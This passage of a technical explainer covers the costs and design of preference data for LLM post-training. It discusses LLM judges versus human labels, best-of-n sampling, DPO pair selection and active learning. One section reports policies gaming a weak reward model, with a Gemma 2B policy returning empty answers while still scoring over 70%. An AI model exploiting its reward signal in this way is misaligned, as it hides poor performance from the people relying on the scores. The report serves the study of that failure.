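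The estimate also used GPT-4's price, although the labels in the experiments came from Google's PaLM 2. None of this changes which label is cheaper, because even at $0.11 the automatic label costs a sixth as much as the human one. But several of the omissions concern human labels, so the true gap in 2023 may have been wider than estimated.

The gap between human and model prices has grown since then. The longer list in OpenAI's *Pricing* still showed the same price for GPT-4 in September 2026, but other models now cost much less. With the same number of tokens, a label costs about $0.0045 from GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.0002 from GPT-6 Luna. At the 2023 price, a human label costs about 12 times as much as one from GPT-4, roughly 150 times as much as one from Sol and roughly 3,000 times as much as one from Luna.

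Longer responses also make human labels more expensive, because people need more time to read them. The instruction and two responses in the 100,000-prompt example total 1,400 tokens, or about 1,050 words. At Google Cloud's 2023 rate, one comparison would cost $2.30 and the whole set would cost $230,000. For $2.30, Sol could compare about 260 such pairs in both orders.

Running a judge more times doesn't always improve its labels. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 separate lines of reasoning for each order of the summaries and averaged the results, which takes 32 runs per label instead of 2. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the sampling temperature. The researchers suspect that random sampling produced worse reasoning than always taking the most likely token.

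### The bill for Tülu 3

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) reports that labelling the preference data for Tülu 3 with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. The dataset started from 271,000 prompts, so labelling cost about 3.7 cents per prompt. GPT-4o scored several responses to each prompt, and the developers paired the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one.

GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so Tülu 3's 3.7 cents per prompt would pay for about 10,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens. In the 100,000-prompt example, the judge reads 5,500 tokens per prompt and writes 500, which would cost about 1.9 cents, or roughly half as much. The Tülu 3 cost therefore looks plausible if the judge read longer texts or gave more than one rating per response.

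If the split between reading and writing is about right, the same job would cost around $8,700 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $430 with GPT-6 Luna. Almost all of the saving since 2024 comes from using a smaller model, so it is a real saving only if the smaller model's labels are good enough.

Such figures go out of date within months. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6.00 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. Scoring the 500,000 responses would have cost $850 before the cut and $170 after it. By October, GPT-6 Luna could score them for $80.

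### When generation costs more than labelling

With an LLM judge, whether sampling or labelling costs more depends mainly on the price of reading a token compared with the price of generating it. Generating a million tokens with a policy on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35. Reading a million tokens costs $2 with Sol and $8 with Claude Fable 5.2. A developer who uses either as a judge will therefore usually spend more on labelling than on generation. Language models read text much more efficiently than they write it, but the judge is larger than the policy and its price includes the seller's margin.

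Longer responses change this only if the judge skips some of the text, because otherwise both costs grow with length. Suppose each response contains 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its 600-token answer. The policy then generates 5.3 billion tokens, which costs about $640 to $1,860. If Luna scores only the answers, labelling still costs $80, so generation costs at least eight times as much. If Luna also reads the reasoning, as the judge for LLM-jp-4 did, labelling costs $580. If Sol reads both, labelling costs $11,600 and is again the larger expense.

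More candidates also increase both costs in the same proportion when the labeller scores each response separately. With 200 candidates per prompt, the policy generates 12 billion tokens for about $1,400 to $4,200, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores them for about $500 to $600. Generation is the larger cost, as it was with five candidates, but the difference can now amount to thousands of dollars. Scoring with Sol would cost $64,000, and comparing all pairs in both orders would cost $17.5 million.

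A developer can reduce the generation cost by sampling from a smaller model. Geng and colleagues estimate that taking the chosen responses from a model with 3 billion parameters cut the computation for generating data to about 6% of what the Tülu 3 recipe needed. A developer can't do this if the responses must come from the policy. Buying responses from a commercial model raises the cost. At Sol's price, generating the 300 million tokens in the five-candidate example would cost $3,000, nearly twice as much as having Sol score them.

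Training in several rounds raises the cost of generation, since the policy changes after each round and the developer samples new responses from it. A reward model can keep scoring them at little extra cost, because the developer pays to build it only once. The developer can't reuse human labels for the new responses, since each label applies only to the two responses the person read. Three rounds of the 100,000-prompt example would need 300,000 human comparisons, which would cost at least $300,000 by Lambert's estimate.

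An LLM judge has to process the new responses too. Lee and colleagues tested a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model, instead of a reward model, scores every response during training. This saves the work of collecting labels and fitting a reward model, but the judge has to run throughout training, so they used the smallest version of PaLM 2 to keep the computation down.

When experts label the responses, generating them adds little to the budget. Two 600-token responses cost at most about $0.0004 to generate at Ornn's rates, while an expert's choice between them may cost $10. Generating 200 responses would cost about $0.04, so a developer who pays for expert labels can afford to generate many and have a reward model choose which two the expert reads.

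## Does drawing more samples give better pairs?

Drawing more samples helps at first, but most of the improvement comes from about the first five samples per prompt. Beyond that, if developers pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, drawing more samples stops improving the trained model and can make it worse. Developers who choose the rejected response differently can still gain a little from more samples.

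### How much better is the best of n?

Suppose the labeller's scores for one prompt's candidates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula for the expected value of any ranked draw. For the highest of n draws it becomes

expected highest score = μ + σ × e(n), where e(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

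Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of draws that fall below x. The factor n is there because any of the n responses could be the best, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that the other n − 1 all score below x.

A table from the University of Washington gives e(n) as 0.56 for two samples, 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates e(n) as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is within 0.01 of the exact values of 2.51 for 100 samples and 2.75 for 200.

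Generating 200 samples instead of 5 takes 40 times as much compute and raises the expected best score by about 1.6 standard deviations. The last hundred samples contribute only 0.24 standard deviations of that gain. Going from four samples to five adds just 0.13, so very little is lost by drawing four per prompt, as the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* does.

These are standard deviations of the labeller's score, not of quality as people judge it. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain in quality is half as large, or 0.8 standard deviations. The real gain may be smaller, because strong selection on an imperfect score also favours responses that exploit the labeller's errors.

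The normal distribution is symmetrical, so the lowest score is on average as far below the mean as the highest is above it. The expected gap between them grows from 2.3 standard deviations with 5 samples to 5.5 with 200.

### Highest against lowest, from 2 samples to 400

Xiao and colleagues tested larger samples in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. Their four policies were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a version they had fine-tuned themselves and in the developer's instruction-tuned version. They followed Meng and colleagues' recipe, with UltraFeedback prompts, ArmoRM as the labeller and DPO for training, but drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt. They evaluated the trained models mainly by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

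None of the four policies improved steadily as the number of samples grew. Llama 3 8B Instruct declined most clearly, and the researchers also report results for it with 2 and 400 samples. The table lists its win rates beside the scores expected under a normal distribution.

| Samples per prompt | Expected highest score | Expected gap, highest to lowest | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
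| 2 | μ + 0.56σ | 1.1σ | 31.9% |
| 5 | μ + 1.16σ | 2.3σ | 45.2% |
| 20 | μ + 1.87σ | 3.7σ | 46.9% |
| 60 | μ + 2.32σ | 4.6σ | 43.0% |
| 200 | μ + 2.75σ | 5.5σ | 43.1% |
| 400 | μ + 2.97σ | 5.9σ | 42.0% |

The model started at 23.8%, so five samples produced almost all of the gain. The fine-tuned Mistral model got most of its gain from just two samples, rising from 6.9% to 15.1%, and reached only 16.0% with five.

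To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to μ + 2σ, μ + σ, μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each policy and trained 84 models in total.

Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ usually worked best. With this pairing, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 48.18%, about 3 points more than with the usual method and five samples. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ, two good responses with a narrow gap between them, gave only 34.63%. That was still better than no training, and the researchers report that none of the 21 pairings left a policy worse than it started.

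A second run with 400 samples shows how much the rejected response mattered. The chosen response in each of these datasets was the highest-scoring one.

| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a rejected response at μ − 2σ is crucial. But in their experiments, rejected responses anywhere from the mean down to μ − 2σ gave nearly the same result, which suggests a looser rule. Results were worse when the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one, or was the very worst of hundreds.

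They attribute the harm from the very worst responses to overfitting, since these pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. They argue mathematically that a huge gap in reward leaves DPO's loss almost flat, so training on the pair barely changes the policy. However, they put the reward model's scores into a loss that uses the policy's own probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often garbled or broken. The policy can easily learn to avoid such answers, but it rarely produces them anyway. Reward scores sometimes have a long tail of extremely low values, so the lowest of many samples can score even lower than a normal distribution predicts.

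### Taking the rejected response from five samples

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the chosen response from all n samples and the rejected response from only five of them, picked at random. As n grows, the chosen response keeps improving while the rejected one stays about as bad as before. With five samples in total, the method is the same as the usual one.

The researchers describe the lowest-scoring of five responses as a stand-in for one at μ − 2σ, but its expected score is μ − 1.16σ. It scores below μ − 2σ only about 11% of the time, and it would take about 27 samples to bring the expected lowest score down to μ − 2σ. The remedy can still work, because a rejected response at μ − σ did almost as well as one at μ − 2σ.

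With this method, all four policies performed better with 200 samples than with 5, although Llama 3 8B Instruct declined slightly after 100. With a different reward model, Skywork, performance rose similarly and then levelled off.

The gain is small for the number of extra samples. The best length-controlled win rate that Xiao and colleagues compare with earlier work is 49.1%, with 400 samples. On the same policy with five samples, Meng and colleagues got 48.2% with DPO and 53.7% with SimPO, so changing the training method raised the win rate more than drawing 80 times as many samples. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests where a language model also judges the answers, the 400-sample model scored 37.3%, higher than both DPO (35.2%) and SimPO (36.5%).

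### Does the chosen response matter more than the gap?

Drawing more samples both raises the quality of the chosen response and widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. They collected five responses to each prompt from existing datasets and other models, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B model on different pairings of these responses.

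With five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, improving the chosen response from second-worst to best while keeping the worst as the rejected one raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. Worsening the rejected response from second-best to worst while keeping the best as the chosen one raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

In a more controlled test, raising the chosen response's reward also improved the win rate more than widening the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses. With the gap nearly constant, raising the chosen response's average reward by 2.2 points added 8.7 percentage points to the win rate, and in another pair of datasets, raising it by 3.0 points added 7.1 percentage points. With the chosen responses unchanged, widening the gap by 1.6 reward points added 1.4 percentage points, and widening it by 3.2 reward points added 0.8 percentage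 points.

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

ideal policy ∝ reference × (p_chosen / p_rejected)^(1/β)

Here p_chosen is the probability of a response among the chosen responses, and p_rejected is its probability among the rejected ones. Training favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Replacing bad rejected responses with even worse ones barely changes the ratio of p_chosen to p_rejected for good responses, which is where the policy needs a training signal.

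Geng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same starting model. They built 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen models of different sizes and measured average performance on 11 benchmarks. Performance rose with the quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and levelled off after that. Improving the chosen response helped while its quality was well below the policy's own level, but improving it beyond that level helped little.

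Geng and colleagues also showed that a policy can go far beyond its chosen responses. They trained a small Llama model to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two, and its average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1. Training the model instead to imitate only the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4.

The two studies' findings may be compatible. Some of the poorer chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' data may have been worse than what the policy could already write, and Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that case. The effect also depends on the benchmark. In the test where chosen quality added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, it added only 0.7 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

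When a developer samples five responses from the policy itself, the best one is already better than the policy's typical answer by the labeller's scores. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that improving it further will bring little, while Pan and colleagues' results suggest that any benefit from more samples will come through the chosen response. Both results fit the small gains Xiao and colleagues found.

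### Extra samples for hard prompts

A developer might draw extra samples only for hard prompts, where five attempts may not produce a good answer. Xiao and colleagues tried this in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, treating a low average reward as a sign of difficulty. For the hardest prompts, they took the chosen response from 20 samples instead of 5. In two versions of the experiment, the Tülu 3 model's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 33.6% and 33.2%, compared with 34.4% when every prompt had five samples. Taking the chosen responses from the much larger Llama 3 70B didn't help either; the win rates were 34.4% and 26.1%.

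The highest-scoring sample may still be a bad answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that a reward model trained only on comparisons can rank responses without indicating whether any is acceptable. On a hard prompt, each extra sample is another chance for an unacceptable answer to receive a high score. Requiring a minimum score from a judge, as LLM-jp-4's filters do, guards against this. But the poor quality of chosen responses can't be the whole explanation, since answers from a stronger model didn't help. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the policy lacks the ability to learn from these prompts.

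Dropping hard prompts worked better. Training the Tülu 3 model on only the easiest 30% of prompts raised its win rate to 38.9%, compared with 33.5% for a random 30%. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 31.4% with the easiest 30% and 29.2% with the full set. Both models also improved on Arena-Hard.

Keeping only some of the prompts saves training time but not necessarily sampling. Xiao and colleagues used ten responses per prompt to measure difficulty, twice as many as they needed to make a pair. They also suggest choosing the share of prompts to keep by testing on AlpacaEval 2, which inflates the later score on the same test. The best share probably depends on the policy, since the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned about equally well from hard and easier prompts.

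### Stopping when another sample isn't worth it

A program can decide after each sample whether to draw another, instead of drawing a fixed number. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a search problem, like deciding after each shop whether to keep looking for a lower price. The developer sets a penalty c for each sample, in the same units as the reward, and the program tries to maximise the best reward found minus the total penalty.

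If the program already knew the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, the expected gain from one more sample would be

σ × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the best response so far exceeds the mean. The program should stop when this gain falls below c. With σ = 1 and c = 0.1, it stops once the best response is about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, which takes five or six samples on average. If σ is 2, the same cost justifies nine or ten samples, because the next response could be much better.

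BEACON isn't given the mean or standard deviation of the scores, so it starts with three samples and updates its estimates after each new one. When deciding whether to stop, it also accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates and the number of samples left. It stops early if the scores are all similar, whether high or low, and continues if they vary widely. It replaces extremely low scores with the current mean so that they don't distort the estimates.

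Wan and colleagues first used BEACON to select a single best answer, and compared it with always taking 32 samples. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B used 6.5 samples on average, 80% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.0%. Llama 3.2 3B used 15.8 samples, and its accuracy fell from 33.4% to 32.8%. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen used 7.8 samples and its win rate fell from 36.0% to 33.5%.

Qwen2.5 7B went through seven rounds of DPO on preference pairs made from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The pairs were drawn from either a fixed 16 samples per problem or between 3 and 16, as chosen by BEACON. Both methods gave similar accuracy on separate test problems, and BEACON needed fewer samples as the rounds went on, presumably because the model's answers became more consistent.

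However, the comparison was uneven because only BEACON's rewards took into account whether the final answer was correct. For example, the researchers doubled a positive score for a correct answer and halved it for a wrong one. The fixed-sample method used the reward model's scores alone. The information about correctness may have made up for any loss from drawing fewer samples. Wan and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

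BEACON's rule also accounts for only the best response, although a preference pair needs a rejected one too. This may not matter much with 3 to 16 samples. If the number of samples is fixed, the expected lowest score is 0.85σ below the mean with 3 samples and 1.77σ below it with 16, both within the range that worked well for Xiao and colleagues.

Sampling one response at a time is slow, since the program must wait for each score. In a test on mathematics problems, drawing four at a time made BEACON 2.3 times as fast but raised the average number of samples from 15.8 to 17.2.

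### More samples or more prompts?

A developer who can generate 200,000 responses could draw 200 for each of 1,000 prompts or 5 for each of 40,000. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies this trade-off for pairs used to train a reward model.

In their analysis, more samples make each pair clearer but the collection of pairs less varied. Suppose response A scores higher than 80% of the policy's responses and response B higher than 40%. If the developer pairs the best of n with a separately drawn response, the fitted reward model will tend to separate A and B by about

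n × log(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. A larger separation is easier to learn from a small dataset. But with a large n, almost every chosen response comes from the very top, so the reward model rarely sees two middling responses compared.

On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs made from 16 samples each trained a reward model about as accurate as 8,192 pairs made from 2 samples each. The 2,048 pairs required 32,768 responses, and the 8,192 pairs required 16,384. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend more samples per prompt when preference labels are scarce, as when people choose the best response, and fewer when labels are cheap. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, two samples beat eight by up to 10 percentage points, but they didn't see fewer samples do better with real responses.

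This doesn't settle the question for DPO, because the researchers trained a reward model but no policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) contains a similar theoretical result for reinforcement learning. If every response takes the same compute, its error bound strongly favours more prompts over more responses per prompt. If reading the prompt takes additional compute, the best number of responses per prompt depends on how that compares with the compute needed to write a response.

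### How far can AlpacaEval 2 support these conclusions?

Most of the evidence on larger samples comes from AlpacaEval 2. If each of its 805 questions counts as either a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Training adds variation. When Xiao and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 model on three random selections of easier prompts, its win rates were 28.2%, 29.6% and 30.8%.

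Meng and colleagues reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples, while Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% from their own version of the recipe. This difference between laboratories is as large as the 3-point advantage of pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ. The researchers also chose that pairing from 21 using the same test. Similar pairings did well across several policies, which makes the advantage more believable, but its exact size is uncertain. The 13.6-point difference between the wide and narrow gaps is much too large to explain this way.

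An AlpacaEval 2 win rate can change with the style of the answers as well as their quality. When Geng and colleagues relabelled one of their datasets with GPT-4o, the resulting model scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 but about the same on average across 11 benchmarks. Its answers were around 200 characters longer, and the researchers think the test's length correction lowered its score.

The benefit of larger samples mostly disappears on tests with fixed answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 76.9% on GSM8K when the chosen response came from 5 samples and 77.3% when it came from 200, with the rejected response taken from 5 samples in both cases. Its scores on a science test were identical, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 40.6% to 39.7%. People did not rate the trained models' answers in any of the experiments on larger samples, so it is unknown whether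 users would notice the difference between 5 samples and 200.

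## Can fewer labels, or none, do the same work?

Fewer labels can train an equally good policy if the candidate responses vary widely in quality. When 30 different models answered each prompt, 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Careful selection brought no consistent gain when every response came from the policy itself. A developer can also replace the judge by marking a larger model's response as better than a smaller model's. This has worked as well as judged data for some policies and much worse for others.

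### Predicting which pair is worth labelling

Active learning avoids judging candidates that never reach the training data. A program first predicts which two responses will make a useful pair, then sends only those two to the judge. With 30 candidates per prompt, the judge evaluates 2 responses instead of 30.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open-weight models from 12 families each write a response to every prompt. A group of small neural networks, which all take their input from the same frozen language model, then predicts the reward of each response. The average of their predictions is the estimated reward r, and the standard deviation s measures how much they disagree. A selection rule uses r and s to choose one pair of responses for each prompt.

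The judge scores the two responses separately on UltraFeedback's four qualities, and the one with the higher average becomes the chosen response. After each batch of prompts, the program retrains the networks on all the labels collected so far, so their predictions improve as the dataset grows.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection rules, both of which look for a wide quality gap. The first, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap that the networks consider plausible:

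optimistic gap = (r_A + k × s_A) − (r_B − k × s_B)

where k sets how much uncertainty to allow for. The second, DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling), draws a random reward for each response from its plausible range and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. A response with an uncertain reward sometimes gets an extreme draw, so the rule tries it now and then.

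Older rules from the study of repeated choices under uncertainty have other aims. InfoMax, for example, picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Suppose three responses have these estimates, and k is 1:

| Response | Estimated reward r | Uncertainty s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.3 |

DeltaUCB pairs B with C because their optimistic gap is 2.3 + 1.3 = 3.6, slightly more than the 3.5 for A and C. InfoMax pairs A with B because the chance that A beats B could be anywhere from 38% to 82%, whereas B has at least an 80% chance of beating C.

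Melikidze and colleagues tested the rules on UltraFeedback's prompts, with the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B model as the policy. The table gives changes in score on a 0-to-1 scale, so +0.100 means 10 percentage points. The score after DPO averages results on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, a test of instruction-following. For the last column, the researchers trained a reward model on the same pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models recognise better responses.

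| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Highest against lowest of 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences as noise if they are below 0.008 after DPO or below 0.02 for reward models. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB are equally good after DPO, and both beat the usual highest-against-lowest rule with a fifteenth of the judging. Two other older rules, which search for the best response, did worse than random selection because they tended to pair two strong responses, which left little difference to learn from.

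Much of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.052 for highest against lowest and 0.036 for random pairs. The ranking stays the same, but DRTS's advantage over random pairs falls from 8.1 points to 4.7.

### How much does better selection save?

Melikidze and colleagues trained on subsets of each dataset and say their method needs as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly, and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset made without active selection.

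The researchers acknowledge that the method reduces labelling but not generation. All 30 models still have to answer every prompt. The study itself needed more computation than an ordinary pipeline, because the judge scored every response in advance so that the researchers could compare many rules.

Selecting 10,000 pairs this way takes 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs take 120,000, because the developer can pick two models at random for each pair before generating anything. If each response has 600 tokens, generating the extra 180,000 costs about $13 to $38 on rented hardware at late-2026 rates. The judge scores 100,000 fewer responses, which saves about $320 with GPT-6.2 Sol but only $16 with GPT-6 Luna, so active selection may save nothing with a cheap judge. A developer who pays people $1 per pair would save $50,000 on labels.

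### When random pairs do just as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares active and random selection under the same labelling budget in online DPO, where the policy generates new responses during training and learns from them as the labels arrive. The experiments trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

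The active rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, estimated from how low a probability the policy assigns to its own responses. From those prompts, it then takes the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward, the reward that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities. This rule also favors wide gaps, but it uses the policy to measure them.

On general instructions, Qwen2.5 7B did better with random pairs, whichever GPT-5 model supplied the labels. The table shows how often the trained policy beat its starting version, according to the same judge.

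| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Other combinations gave mixed results. When Skywork, a strong reward model, labelled for harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B reached 60.9% with random pairs and 61.5% with active selection. With GPT-5 mini as the labeller, the same policy reached 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with active selection. Active selection sometimes scored higher, but usually by less than the variation between training runs.

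Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs, or 20.2 times as long. At October's rental price for an H100, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 13 cents, less than one human label. Active selection didn't save human labels in these tests, but if it had, the extra time would have been worth paying for.

### High win rates from a weak reward model

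Oh and colleagues also used an older, weaker reward model, based on DeBERTa, to test the effect of poor labels. On the harmlessness prompts with random pairs, Qwen3 1.7B reached a win rate of 97.9% as scored by the same reward model, but its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2B lost 11.5 and 12.4 points on average over three runs, though results varied very widely between runs.

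Some of the resulting policies produced nonsense. One answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election. In another run, a reward model built for safety supplied the labels. Gemma 2B's answers initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 the policy returned an empty response to all 16 test prompts. Its win rate was still above 70%. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the result, so the policy could win by exploiting the reward model's errors.

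With the DeBERTa reward model, active selection reduced the three policies' losses in the harmlessness tests to between 0.4 and 2.1 points. But it didn't do so reliably. On general instructions with the same reward model, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The candidate answers in ActiveUltraFeedback differed much more in quality. A pool of 30 models of very different sizes produces both excellent and terrible answers to most prompts, so a rule that selects pairs with a wide quality gap has many to choose from. Samples from one policy are more alike, so a random pair is not much worse than a selected one.

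The studies also predicted the gap differently. Melikidze and colleagues used networks trained on the judge's labels, so their predictions could differ from the policy's. Oh and colleagues used the policy's own implicit rewards. These are all zero at the start of training, so the rule has no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, it picks pairs that the policy already separates clearly. If the policy ranks them correctly, DPO gives them little weight and the policy learns little from them.

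The choice of prompts may also have hurt the results. Oh and colleagues sum uncertainty over the tokens of a response, so their measure favours prompts with long answers and may also favour difficult ones. Xiao and colleagues found that weak policies learned less from hard prompts than from easy ones.

The studies also differ in scale, since Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples per setting and Melikidze and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts. Oh and colleagues tried only one active rule, and they note that others might do better. Their result is a good reason to compare any selection rule with random pairs before adopting it, but it doesn't contradict the gains from a varied pool of models.

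### Why does theory favour near-ties?

In most theories of active learning, the best question to ask is one whose answer is hard to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that a label gives about the difference between two rewards is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the first response wins. For a tie, p is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. If the rewards differ by 3, p is 0.95 and the product is 0.045. A label on a tied pair therefore carries more than five times as much information, which seems to recommend the opposite of DRTS and DeltaUCB.

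Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, develop this idea for reward models that must put every pair in the right order. Their method estimates the reward difference for each pair, with a confidence interval around it. Once the interval excludes zero, the order is settled and more labels on that pair are unnecessary. The program labels the pair with the largest value of

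half the width of the interval − |estimated difference|

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.3 ± 0.8. The uncertainty minus the difference is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the program labels the second. A rule that chose the pair with the largest uncertainty would label the first, although its order is already clear.

In theory, the saving in labels can be large. Zhao and Jun consider d unrelated pairs, one with a small reward difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. The number of labels needed is proportional to d/ε² for a standard method that spreads its labels evenly, and to d + 1/ε² for their method. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the standard method needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

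But the closest pairs are not always the best ones to label. In a simulation, a rule that always picked the pair nearest to a tie did much worse than the other methods. The hard pairs were all similar, so the program kept learning about one feature and learned little about the rest. Zhao and Jun's rule avoids this because it also takes into account the width of the interval. On Anthropic's human preference data, it produced more accurate reward models than five other methods, including random selection. Zhao and Jun trained only a linear layer on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, and did not establish how a better reward model affects the final policy.

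### Choosing pairs for the policy instead

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the final policy. They ask which pairs bring a DPO-trained policy closest to the best possible one, measured by average reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall is at most

(C / n) × tr(I Σ⁻¹)

where n is the number of labelled pairs and C is a constant. The matrix Σ records which features the paired responses differ in, and I records how strongly each feature affects what the policy writes. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. They also prove a lower bound with the same trace, so no way of using the labels can do much better for a given choice of pairs.

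A small example shows what the formula recommends. Suppose only two features matter, each pair differs in just one of them, and the first affects the policy nine times as strongly as the second. If a share w of the labels goes to pairs that differ in the first feature, the trace is

9 / w + 1 / (1 − w)

Splitting the labels evenly between the two features gives 20. Putting three-quarters of them on the first feature gives 16, the lowest possible value, so the developer needs a fifth fewer labels for the same guarantee. The second feature still gets a quarter of the labels, because the policy can't learn about it otherwise.

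This formula favours pairs whose responses differ in ways that affect the policy, not near-ties in particular. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, so the constant C can include the effect of how close the two rewards are.

Han and colleagues tested the method with small models. They trained GPT-2 Large on 175 comparisons of film-review text, and Pythia 2.8B on 50% or 60% of Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs. Both models did better when trained on pairs chosen by the method than on the same number of arbitrary pairs. The researchers didn't compare the method with a rule that selects pairs with wide gaps, so it's unclear which would work better.

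The theory and the DPO results can both be right because reward models and policies benefit from different training pairs. A reward model that has to order every pair needs to be trained on close ones. Confusing two nearly equal responses does very little harm to a policy, since either would be a good answer. Training on a pair with a wide gap can also help the policy even if the selecting networks already rate response C as bad with high confidence, because the policy may still write responses like it.

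Wide gaps also reduce label errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 45% of labels will be wrong if two rewards differ by 0.2, but only 5% will be wrong if they differ by 3. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB to this lower noise.

The results partly fit this distinction. InfoMax, which seeks uncertain outcomes, did about as well as random selection for reward models but clearly worse for DPO. However, DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model, so wide gaps did not hurt reward-model training either.

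### Leaving out the judge

Geng and colleagues removed the judge. In their method, delta learning, two models of different sizes from the same family answer each prompt, and the developer marks the larger model's response as chosen. The label is a guess based on the models' general ability, and nobody checks whether it is right for a particular prompt.

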